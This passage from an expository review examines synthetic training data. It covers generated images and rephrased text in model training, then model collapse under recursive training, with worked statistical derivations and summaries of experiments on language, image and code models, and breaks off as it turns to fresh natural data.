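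Fan and colleagues also computed k for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It was higher for classes that Stable Diffusion drew recognisably, while variety within a class made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with Hataya and colleagues' explanation, but Fan and colleagues compared the classes after lowering the guidance scale, which had already restored some variety. A lack of variety probably limits performance at ordinary settings, and once a developer has fixed that, the main obstacle becomes the classes that the generator can't draw recognisably.

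Fan and colleagues trained CLIP models on web captions, pairing each caption with its original image, a generated one, or both. Training on both kinds of image worked better than training on generated images alone. The table shows average accuracy on 15 classification tests.

| Captions | Generated only | Natural only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 8 million | 27.4% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
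| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

The benefit of adding generated images almost disappeared at the largest scale. Some of the benefit may also have come from having more images, because a model trained on both natural and generated images saw two images per caption instead of one.

### A fairer comparison

A generator can only produce information about the world that was in its training data or its prompts, so an alternative to training on its output is to train directly on the relevant part of its training data. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier studies often compared generated pictures made for a specific task with a general collection of real ones. Any advantage for the generated pictures could therefore have come from the choice of relevant subjects rather than from the use of a generator.

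Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned web images. For each of five classification tasks, Geng and colleagues collected images of the task's classes from LAION-2B and generated others with Stable Diffusion. They discarded images that matched their class poorly from both sets, then trained a CLIP model further on one set or the other.

At equal sizes, the retrieved images matched or beat the generated ones on every task. The difference was largest for recognising aircraft models, where CLIP started at 64.9% accuracy and reached 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and 82.7% with 139,000 retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the result worse.

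Geng and colleagues then tested whether the generator's low-level traces or wrong content caused the difference. They added noise to the retrieved images and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which introduced the traces but left the content largely intact. For aircraft, even a little of this processing reduced accuracy. For ImageNet's broader classes, accuracy did not fall significantly until the processing was fairly strong. But training on strongly processed images still gave higher accuracy than training on images generated from scratch, so wrong content must matter as well. Many of the generated Airbus A320s had the wrong number of engines or wheels, details that distinguish aircraft models.

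Three of these studies also suggest that models learn useful visual features from generated pictures better than they learn the right labels. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on generated pictures, and it scored only 42.9%, compared with 76.1% or more for models trained on photographs. But when they kept its encoder and trained only a new final layer on photographs for ten other tasks, it averaged 68.4%, slightly above the 65.7% and 66.5% of two encoders trained on ImageNet photographs. Hataya and colleagues found that a method that learns features without labels lost only 1.4 points when 80% of the pictures were generated. In Geng and colleagues' aircraft test, 500,000 generated pictures and 15,000 retrieved ones produced about equally good features, but when CLIP named the aircraft without a newly trained layer, it scored 28.9% after training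 on the generated pictures and 39.5% after training on the retrieved ones. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of generated pictures by using them to train the features and a smaller set of natural examples to teach the labels.

### Where generated pictures help

Developers can't always retrieve natural examples directly from the generator's training data, which may be private or contain few examples of what they need. Geng and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained Stable Diffusion further on real medical images. A classifier trained on the resulting generated images did better than one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. This fits the argument about information, because the extra training gave the generator medical information that LAION lacked. A good average score wouldn't show whether such a generator can produce images of rare findings, like the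 pink melanomas in the example.

Some skills are also hard to teach with ordinary web pictures, because captions seldom include details such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) built training data for ten such skills in *VisionFoundry*. GPT-5.2 wrote a question, its answer and a detailed prompt for an image that showed the answer, such as a red cube to the left of a blue sphere. A Google image model generated the picture, and another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked whether it matched the answer. If a picture still failed after a few attempts to correct it, the software discarded the whole example.

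Zhou and colleagues trained three vision-language models on only 10,000 of these examples, and all three improved on all five measures of visual perception. Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 66.0% to 76.5% on a test of three-dimensional perception. Its results on general tests were mixed, with a loss of about one point on two of them. Another model, MiMo-VL-7B, rose from 50.5% to 81.6% on the general test MMBench. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better perception helped it, but a gain of 31 points from so few examples probably comes more from learning to answer in the expected format.

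They also found that models learned perception better from 2,000 generated examples plus 2,000 natural ones than from 4,000 natural ones. But they designed the generated examples for these skills and drew the natural ones at random from a general collection. Geng and colleagues' objection applies here, because natural examples selected for the same skills might have done as well or better. The result still shows that a developer can produce useful training data for a specific weakness without collecting or labelling any photographs, which may be reason enough to do it.

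Natural data for recognising forged paintings are very scarce. In *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries*, Ostmeyer, Schaerf and colleagues (2023) used images of 126 genuine van Goghs, 212 paintings by similar artists and only 19 human-made forgeries and imitations. They added 30 Stable Diffusion pictures in van Gogh's style to the examples of paintings not by him.

Adding generated pictures to the training data raised the share of human forgeries that the better classifier caught from 71% to 87%, and the classifier still recognised 96% of the genuine paintings. Without any human forgeries in the training data, the generated pictures raised the share from 27% to 66%. The exact figures are uncertain, because each test included only about three forgeries and all ten tests drew on the same 19 forgeries. However, the second gain is large, and generated pictures also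 helped with another type of classifier and with forgeries of Modigliani and Raphael.

The labels explain much of this success. A picture generated by Stable Diffusion is a correct example of "not by van Gogh" even if it imitates him clumsily. In contrast, a generated picture of an Airbus with the wrong engines is a wrong example of an A320. Quality still matters, though, because pictures from a generator that hadn't been adapted to van Gogh's style helped little or not at all.

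### Rephrased text and text written from scratch

Developers add generated text to language-model training mainly because high-quality human text is limited and because they hope models will learn faster from cleaner text. They can have a generator rephrase existing pages, which keeps most of the human content, or have it write new text from a topic or a few keywords.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches by training more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. Mistral 7B, a small open model, produced three kinds of synthetic text: pages rewritten in a clear, encyclopedic style, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based on keywords from the crawl. The study measured each model's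 loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) on held-out text from varied sources, including Wikipedia.

| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No significant advantage |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, at large data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |
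| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The kind of synthetic text and its share of the training data both matter. For rephrased encyclopedic text, Kang and colleagues put the best share at about 30%. This figure is approximate because the finer search that produced it tested no shares between 20% and 50%. For synthetic textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small training runs and rose in larger ones.

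A bigger generator didn't always produce better training text. Text rephrased by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was better for training than text from the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version's text was no better than the 8-billion version's, and its encyclopedic text was worse.

Adding text from q can improve a model, probably because the test text didn't come from the same distribution as the web text. An unfiltered crawl contains menus, advertisements and spam, so it also differs from the books and articles in the test. Rephrasing could remove some of this clutter, but the evidence for this explanation is incomplete. When Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies, the raw crawl was closer to the test text than the synthetic text was, so any advantage of the synthetic text must come from something other than its word frequencies.

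They also fitted the loss to the formula

L(D) = B / D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. A gap between the training and test distributions should raise E. Nearly every mixture with synthetic text had a lower estimated E than web text alone, and the mixture with one-third encyclopedic text had the lowest. But E describes a limit that no experiment can reach. The fits even gave pure textbooks a lower E than web text, although models trained on textbooks alone did clearly worse in the actual runs.

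Kang and colleagues present their results as evidence against an earlier finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that even 1% synthetic data can harm a model in a single round of training. The two results may be compatible. If the natural training text comes from the same distribution as the test text, adding generated text can only move the training data away from the test text. If the natural text is a messy web crawl and the test text is cleaner, generated text can bring the training data closer to the test text.

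The objection that Geng and colleagues raised about images may also apply to the comparison with an unfiltered crawl. Developers usually filter web text before training, and Kang and colleagues liken rephrasing to aggressive filtering, so some of the five- to tenfold speed-up might disappear in a comparison with a well-filtered crawl. Kang and colleagues also measured loss rather than testing reasoning or factual knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the speed-up would carry over to those abilities.

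### Deliberate use and accidental contamination

Developers have used synthetic text deliberately for years. According to a survey by Kang and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi models pioneered textbook-style training data. The 2024 Phi-4 report argues that such data particularly improve reasoning when adding more web text brings little benefit, but acknowledges weaker factual knowledge and a greater risk of made-up claims. In 2025, Meta described training Llama 4 on synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage between general pre-training and the final training. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes SynthLLM, a method that turns pre-training documents into new material for mathematical reasoning.

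Unlike the owner of a contaminated dataset, developers who know that their data are synthetic can choose a low guidance scale, reword ambiguous prompts, discard pictures that don't match their labels and adjust the synthetic share. They can also set aside natural data for testing, which would have exposed the missed pink melanomas. But checking pictures one at a time can't reveal that a subtype is missing, and generated data may carry traits of the generator that aren't visible in their content.

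Somewhere between a tenth and a third of the text on the English web is synthetic, which is close to the share that worked best in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Contamination can still be harmful if developers add synthetic text without counting what the crawl already contains. If a crawl is one-third synthetic and a developer adds enough rephrased text to make up 30% of the final mixture, about 53% of the mixture is synthetic, well above the best share in those experiments.

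The effect also depends on how the text was generated. A human article polished by a chatbot resembles Kang and colleagues' rephrased pages, while an article written by a chatbot from a one-line prompt is closer to their generated textbooks, which were harmful in much smaller amounts. Counts of AI-generated pages mostly combine the two, so developers can't use them to tell which effect to expect.

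## Model collapse when each model trains on the last

When each generative model trains on the previous one's output, each model's errors become part of the next model's training data. *Model collapse* is the gradual loss of the original data's distribution over such a series of models.

### The replacement loop and its three errors

In the simplest loop, a developer fits a generator to n natural examples, draws n samples from it, and fits a new generator to those samples alone. The new generator supplies the training data for the next one, and so on. This is called *replacement* because each generation's data replace the earlier data, so no natural examples are used after the first fit.

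Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a paper in Nature, name three errors that can build up in this loop:

- *Statistical approximation error* comes from drawing a finite number of samples, which may by chance miss rare cases or misstate how common they are. Shumailov and colleagues consider it the main error.
- *Functional expressivity error* comes from a model family that can't represent the data. Suppose the data form two clusters, around −3 and 3, and the model is a single bell curve. Even with unlimited data, the best fit is centred on 0, where there were almost no examples. The next bell curve can copy the first one exactly, so without the other errors this damage happens only once.
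- *Functional approximation error* comes from imperfect training, which may not find the best model in the family even when one exists.

They also distinguish two stages. In *early model collapse*, the models start to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In *late model collapse*, they converge to a distribution that looks little like the original and often has much lower variance. Early collapse is easy to overlook because most of the output is still normal.

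Other papers use the term more broadly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) applies it to any decline in generators' performance as they train on more and more synthetic data. Two studies that report collapse may therefore have measured different things, such as lost words, lower variance or worse test scores.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The one-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, is simple enough to work out exactly. It has two parameters, the mean μ and the variance σ². Each generation draws n samples from the previous curve and computes their average m_t and variance s_t². The variance estimate is the sum of squared distances from the average, divided by n − 1 to make it *unbiased*, meaning correct on average.

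The average of n samples differs from the mean of the curve they came from by random noise with variance s²/n. So

m_t = m_(t−1) + (s_(t−1) / √n) · z_t,

where z_t is a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise in each round is independent of the noise before it, so the squared errors add up. The estimated variance is correct on average in every round, so each round adds σ²/n to the expected squared error:

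E[(m_t − μ)²] = t · σ² / n

The variance changes by multiplication instead:

s_t² = s_(t−1)² · C_t / (n − 1)

Here C_t is the sum of n − 1 squared draws from the standard bell curve. Its average is n − 1, so the multiplier averages 1 and the expected variance stays at σ² in every generation.

Yet the variance of almost any single chain of models shrinks towards zero. To see why in a simpler case, suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability, so that the multiplier averages 1. After two rounds, the four equally likely outcomes are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 times the original variance. These also average 1, but three of the four are below 1, because a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves only 75%. As the rounds continue, the average stays the same only because a shrinking minority of chains have very large variances.

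For the bell curve, the logarithm of the multiplier averages about −1/(n − 1), so the typical variance after t rounds is

s_t² ≈ σ² · exp(−t / (n − 1)).

With n = 100, it halves in about 69 generations (99 · ln 2). The table gives approximate values for an original variance of 1.

| Generations | Average variance | Median variance | Chains with less variance than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 59% |
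| 69 | 1 | 0.50 | 72% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.13 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | 99% |

Rare chains also account for most of the average squared error of the mean. In a typical chain, the mean moves in smaller steps as the variance shrinks, and it settles at a wrong value. For large n, about half of all chains settle within 0.8σ of the true mean. The average squared error still grows without limit, because a few chains keep a large variance for a long time and their means drift far from the true mean. Both facts appear in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 while the expected distance from the original distribution goes to infinity.

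### How fast sampling noise causes collapse

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved a limit on how long the bell curve can keep its spread:

P(s_t > ε) ≤ (σ / ε) · exp(−t / (4n − 1))

For n = 100, this guarantees that at least 95% of chains have lost nine-tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,100 generations. The typical chain loses that much in about 460. In both calculations, the number of generations grows in proportion to n. With a million samples per generation, the typical variance would take about 690,000 generations to halve. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow in practice if developers fit their models nearly optimally.

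Sampling noise also matters less if each generation draws more samples than the last. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that, for data with variance 1, doubling the sample size every generation keeps the expected squared error of the mean below 2/n, where n is the first generation's sample size, because 1/n + 1/(2n) + 1/(4n) + … adds up to 2/n. But by the twentieth doubling, the developer would need about a million times as many samples as in the first generation.

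The models in the experiments below degraded within ten rounds, which is too fast for the sampling noise of a simple, well-fitted model alone to explain. Neural networks estimate millions of parameters from each dataset, and they make systematic errors that don't average out. For example, if the sampling settings favour typical outputs and cut the variance by 10% every round, the variance halves in about seven rounds, however many samples the developer draws.

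### Rare words disappear for good

A similar calculation works for data made of separate items, such as words. Suppose a word has probability 0.001 and a generation consists of 1,000 words. The probability that the word never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If the next model sets each word's probability to its share of the sample, an absent word gets a probability of zero and no later generation can produce it.

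A word that survives the first round may disappear in the next one. Let λ be the number of times a word occurs in the original data. Suresh and colleagues show that, as long as the word is a small part of the whole, the probability that it has disappeared after k rounds is approximately

exp(−λ · g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k).

| Occurrences in the original data | Lost after 10 rounds | Lost after 100 rounds |
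|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Almost never | 14% |

A word that is ten times as common as another lasts about ten times as long. If the loop continued indefinitely, only one word would remain, and each word's chance of being that one would equal its original share.

Suresh and colleagues also ran the loop on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. Each generation produced a million tokens. Their formulas are for models that ignore context, but still closely predicted how many words survived.

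A neural language model gives every word at least a tiny probability, so a word that has disappeared from the training data could come back by chance unless the sampling settings exclude it. Even if it did, the new training data would contain no information about how common the word should be or when to use it.

### Language models

For their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta already trained on human text. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2. To produce an artificial dataset of the same size, they cut the original training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-125m on these continuations and used it to generate the next dataset. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

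On the real WikiText-2 test set, the model's perplexity was 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, erasing about a quarter to a third of the improvement from that fine-tuning. These later models still performed much better than the model before fine-tuning.

In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and perplexity rose only slightly. The original data probably caused most of the improvement over the first version, but the second version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

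Over the generations, more of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, as one would expect when the tails disappear. But later models also produced some sequences that the first model would almost never have produced, because they had learned errors from earlier models. In one example, the ninth generation continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

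Repetition like this is common in generated text, so Shumailov and colleagues tested whether it caused the collapse. When they penalised the models for repeating themselves, perplexity doubled compared with the original. The penalty led the models to produce less suitable words, and the next generation was trained on those.

The decline in this experiment was probably milder than it would be in a pure replacement loop, because the prompts came from real articles, every generation started from a model trained on human text, and the researchers used real validation data to choose which model would generate the next dataset. Generating text by *beam search* probably made the decline worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random, which narrows the text in every round, much like the 10% cut in the bell-curve example.

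### Image generators

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied three kinds of loop in which image generators train on the output of earlier ones. According to the summary in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), one loop used only synthetic data, another added synthetic data to existing real data, and the third brought in fresh real data every generation. Only the third avoided degradation.

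Alemohammad and colleagues measured precision, which reflects the quality of the generated pictures, and recall, which reflects how much of the variety in real pictures they cover. Without enough fresh real pictures in the training data, precision or recall fell progressively, and noticeably within a few generations. The researchers call this Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease.

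*Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse* (Bohacek and Farid, 2023) tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. Bohacek and Farid chose 900 photographs of faces, 30 from each of 30 groups defined by age, gender and race, and had the generator make a version of each. They then retrained the generator's denoising network on these generated pictures, had the retrained generator make 900 new ones, and repeated the cycle five times. They left the encoder and decoder unchanged.

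They ran the experiment with different shares of generated pictures, from 100% down to 3.3% (one picture in each group of 30). At every share, the faces improved slightly after the first round but were badly distorted by the fifth. With more than 10% generated pictures, the faces also became very similar to each other. A version retrained only on real photographs showed no decline, so retraining itself was not the cause.

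Generated pictures tend to have stronger colours and contrast than photographs, and some have misshapen faces. Neither difference explains the collapse, because the generator collapsed just as quickly when Bohacek and Farid matched the colours to those of real photographs, or removed the worst pictures before each round.

The damage also spread beyond faces. After retraining on a set with 25% generated faces, the generator often put the same distorted texture into pictures of other subjects, such as a dog walker in a field of sunflowers. The denoising network may have learned and amplified low-level traces of its own output, which matching colours or removing ugly pictures would leave in place. But Bohacek and Farid didn't test this explanation, and they list the cause as an open question.

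Five more rounds of training on real photographs alone repaired only part of the damage. The generator returned to its original quality by a standard measure that compares whole sets of pictures. However, some faces remained distorted, and pictures matched their prompts less well, with an average score of 27.3 compared with 35.1 for the original generator.

It is unclear how far the 3.3% result applies to ordinary training. Each round used only 900 pictures of one kind of subject and went through them 50 times, while developers train commercial generators on billions of varied pictures. The result also differs sharply from that of the OPT-125m experiment, where a small share of original text prevented most of the decline.

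### Code models

Code is useful for testing model collapse because software can check whether a program works. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code-writing models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, and the next model trained on 5,000 of those programs. The table shows how often a single attempt solved a problem on two standard coding tests, before the first round and after the fifth.

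| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% → 7.3% | 29.4% → 1.9% |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4% → 10.4% | 49.2% → 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2% → 4.3% | 58.2% → 8.2% |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7% → 13.4% | 38.8% → 21.4% |

Qwen2.5-Coder started as the best model but ended as the worst on HumanEval+, so a high initial score doesn't protect a model from decline. In these runs, the developers' software kept every program, working or not. Filtering the programs changed the size of the drop, but every model still ended below its starting score.

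In their main comparison, Song and colleagues measure each model against its own starting point. The comparison lacks a control like the one Bohacek and Farid ran with real photographs, which here would be a model trained for just as long on 5,000 human-written programs. Training on such a small set can make a model worse at other problems even if people wrote all of it, so some of the drop may come from the narrow training rather than the generated code.

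### Losses that ordinary scores miss

A test that counts how often a category appears can miss the loss of its most typical members. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained generators on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Each round mixed fresh real pictures with pictures from the previous generator, some of which the researchers had altered with noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level.

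The two results are compatible because noise moves pictures both into and out of a category. Suppose a set of 1,000 pictures includes 200 bags, 100 of which are typical. Noise makes 43 of the typical bags look odd and makes 20 shirts look enough like bags that the classifier labels them as bags. The classifier now counts 220 bags, although only 57 typical ones remain. A developer who tracked only the number of bags would conclude that the generator had become better at making them.

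Perplexity can also be misleading. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained GPT-2 on WikiText-2 for an initial generation and ten more. The table gives the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions on a fixed set of prompts, and its perplexity on the validation text.

| Generation | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
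| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 |

By generation 3, entropy had fallen by 39%, but perplexity was still better than at the start. Zhang calls this hidden decline *silent collapse* and argues that developers could use entropy as an early warning. In five runs on simple children's stories, entropy fell to a worrying level a median of two generations before perplexity rose sharply.

The early improvement may simply have come from real articles in the training data. In the experiment on stories, the planned share of synthetic data was 25% in generation 1, 75% in generation 3 and 100% in generation 4. If the GPT-2 experiment followed the same plan, the first three generations were still learning from real articles, which would lower both perplexity and entropy, and perplexity doubled in the first generation trained without any. A fall in entropy isn't always a bad sign, since a model that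 predicts a text better is also less uncertain about it. The warning would be more convincing if Zhang had compared the entropy with that of a model trained for as long on real text alone.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, propose measuring the variety of the output itself. An encoder turns each generated sentence into a vector of m numbers. The software places these vectors side by side in a matrix M and computes

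log det(M · Mᵀ) = Σ log λ_j, summed over j = 1 to m,

where the eigenvalues λ_j measure how much the vectors extend in each of m directions. The sum falls sharply when even one direction almost disappears. In two dimensions, eigenvalues of 4 and 4 give log 16, or 2.77, while 7.9 and 0.1 give log 0.79, or −0.24, although both pairs add up to 8. The measure resembles the variance in the bell-curve example but covers many dimensions at once.

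Calculating the score requires only the model's output, so outsiders could use it to monitor a chatbot whose weights are private. But the score doesn't show whether the lost variety was useful, because a model that stopped making several kinds of mistake might also score lower.

### Repeated rewriting by a fixed model

Text can also pass through a language model many times without anyone training a new model. For example, one person may translate a paragraph with a chatbot, and another may then have a chatbot polish it. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, tested this by having models rephrase 450 sentences from book, film-script and news collections, then rephrase the results, and so on for 50 rounds.

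When the models rewrote a sentence repeatedly and always chose the most probable token, the sentences usually settled into a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models drew tokens at random, they produced many more distinct sentences. Repeated rewriting could increase or reduce variety, depending on the settings and the first sentence.

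Repeated rewriting differs from model collapse because the model's weights stay the same. The probability of turning sentence a into sentence b is the same in round 50 as in round 1, whereas in model collapse these probabilities change every round. A user can therefore give the model a new human sentence after 50 rounds of rewriting and get as good a result as before. In model collapse, 50 rounds of training damage the model itself, which affects every user.

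Repeated rewriting can still destroy information about the original text. If two different sentences lead to the same cycle, a reader who sees only the result can't tell which one was the original. The rewritten text could also contribute to model collapse if developers train models on it.

### What these designs assume

In most of these experiments, a single generator trains on its own output or that of its direct predecessor. A web crawl contains output from many generators, whose errors may partly cancel out. People also choose what to publish, so the web probably contains fewer failed outputs than these datasets do. The language and code models were small, with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. Nobody has published a ten-generation experiment in which each generation is a full-size commercial model trained from scratch.

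The most important assumption is that developers discard the earlier data. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) calls training only on the last generation's output the most extreme case, which is useful for seeing how models change from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues' general formula allows a mixture of original data, the previous generation's data and new output, but their proofs, like the bell-curve calculation, use data from a single generation.

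New web pages join old ones instead of replacing them. Many pages in today's crawls are older than ChatGPT, and developers can keep copies of earlier crawls. In the replacement loop, a word that one generation fails to produce is lost for good only because the developer has also thrown away the earlier text that contained it.

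## When real data or checking prevents collapse

The alternative to replacement is *accumulation*, in which developers train each model on all the earlier data as well as the new data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that accumulation largely prevents the steady worsening that replacement causes, even when all the data added after the first generation are synthetic.

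### Why keeping old data limits the error

Their proof is for linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of d input numbers. The outputs in the data also contain random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T natural examples. To make the next batch, the software takes the same T inputs, computes the model's predictions and adds fresh noise of the same size. The first model's expected squared error is

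E_1 = σ² · d / (T − d − 1)

Let w_n be the weights of model n, and let e_n be the error that the noise in batch n would cause in a fit to that batch alone. Under replacement, each model inherits its predecessor's weights plus a new error:

w_n = w_(n−1) + e_n

The errors are independent, so the expected squared error after n generations is n · E_1.

Under accumulation, model n learns from n batches of equal size, and its weights are the average of the weights that each batch would give on its own. The first n − 1 batches average to w_(n−1), and the newest batch gives w_(n−1) + e_n. The average over all n batches is therefore

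w_n = w_(n−1) + e_n / n

Batch n adds E_1/n² to the expected squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.645 times E_1.

The table compares error in four regimes, scaled so that the first model's error is 1. In the second regime, model n trains on n batches, all generated by the model before it. In the last regime, every batch is natural data.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation | All natural |
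|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 | 0.001 |

Larger synthetic datasets slow the growth of the error but don't stop it, so keeping the old data matters, not just having more data. The last column shows that after 100 generations of accumulation, the model is slightly worse than the first one, although the same amount of natural data would have made it 100 times better.

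The proof assumes that a generator's only fault is random noise, and systematic faults are harder to contain. In the bell-curve example, sampling settings that cut the variance by 10% each round halved it in about seven rounds under replacement. Under accumulation, the cut affects only the newest batch, so round n multiplies the variance of the whole pool by 1 − 0.1/n. The variance then takes about 1,500 rounds to halve, but it still shrinks towards zero because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit.

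### Experiments with accumulated data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of stories in simple language. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model from scratch on either that dataset alone or TinyStories plus all the datasets generated so far. The table shows the loss on held-out stories from TinyStories, where lower is better.

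| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9M parameters) | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 (9M), temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2 (12M) | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2 (42M) | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2 (126M) | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The row for temperature 0.3 shows the effect of a systematic fault, because a low temperature makes rare words rarer in every generation. Under replacement, the loss reached 9.85 by the tenth model, compared with 2.91 at temperature 1. Temperature made almost no difference over four generations of accumulation.

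Accumulation lowered the loss slightly, but this doesn't show that the synthetic stories taught the models anything new, because the first models had trained on the original stories only once and could still learn more from them. In a version with a fifth of the stories, accumulating four batches lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while training on the original stories three times lowered it to 1.99. The experiment also doesn't test whether accumulation preserves the variety of human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories.

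The results for other kinds of data were less uniform. A diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules kept a nearly constant loss over eight generations of accumulation. An older type of image generator, the *variational autoencoder*, produced almost the same face every time after repeated replacement. With accumulation, its error still rose, but much more slowly. Its faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses largely disappeared. The model could still reconstruct glasses from a photograph of someone wearing them, but it generated them less often in new faces.

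Gerstgrasser and colleagues also discuss a conflicting result from Martínez and colleagues, whose image generator deteriorated quickly even though its training data accumulated. This seems to have happened only when each generation added twice as much data as the pool already contained. The newest batch then always makes up two-thirds of the pool, so its weight doesn't shrink as 1/n and the argument above doesn't apply.

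### Small synthetic shares and the limit on improvement

A bounded error can still be a serious problem if developers expect larger datasets to keep improving their models. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of training on a mixture. In their regression model, a share p of the examples is synthetic, and the outputs of these examples follow a slightly wrong rule. Let c² be the average squared difference between the outputs of the wrong rule and the right one. With n examples and many more examples than weights, the error on natural data is approximately

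σ² · d/n + p² · c²

Only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second remains because a model that can't tell real examples from synthetic ones learns a weighted average of the two rules. That average differs from the right rule by a fraction p of the gap between the two. The error therefore levels off unless the synthetic share goes to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues call this *strong model collapse* and say that even 1% synthetic data can cause it.

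In this formula, however, a share of 1% does very little damage. Squaring 0.01 gives a limit of 0.0001 · c², compared with 0.09 · c² for a share of 30%. If σ² and c² both equal 1, the limit equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples per weight for a share of 1%, but at only 11 for a share of 30%. So the claim about 1% is correct for unlimited data, but a developer with a finite dataset might never notice the effect.

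Giving synthetic examples less weight in training lowers the limit but removes it only when their weight reaches zero. This approach also requires knowing which examples are synthetic.

The evidence from neural networks is weaker than the proof. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error leveled off as Dohmatob and colleagues predicted. With GPT-2 models trained on simple stories, moderate shares of synthetic data only delayed the improvement from more data. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually or become very slow, but their runs didn't reach that point. They also predict that poor synthetic data will often harm larger models more. In tests on purely synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion training tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion.

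Strong collapse is consistent with the bound for accumulation, which also leaves an error that never disappears. In both cases, synthetic data can't make a model much more accurate than its natural data allow. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for a simple statistical model of language. Training only on synthetic data always led to collapse, and models trained on a mixture with natural data stayed close to the original distribution only if the amount of synthetic data was limited.

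### Fresh natural data in every round

The regimes described so far add no natural data after the first round, but people continue to write and take photographs. Two theoretical papers from 2026 include this new data. Let r be the natural share of each new batch. In both papers, the training software isn't told which examples are natural.

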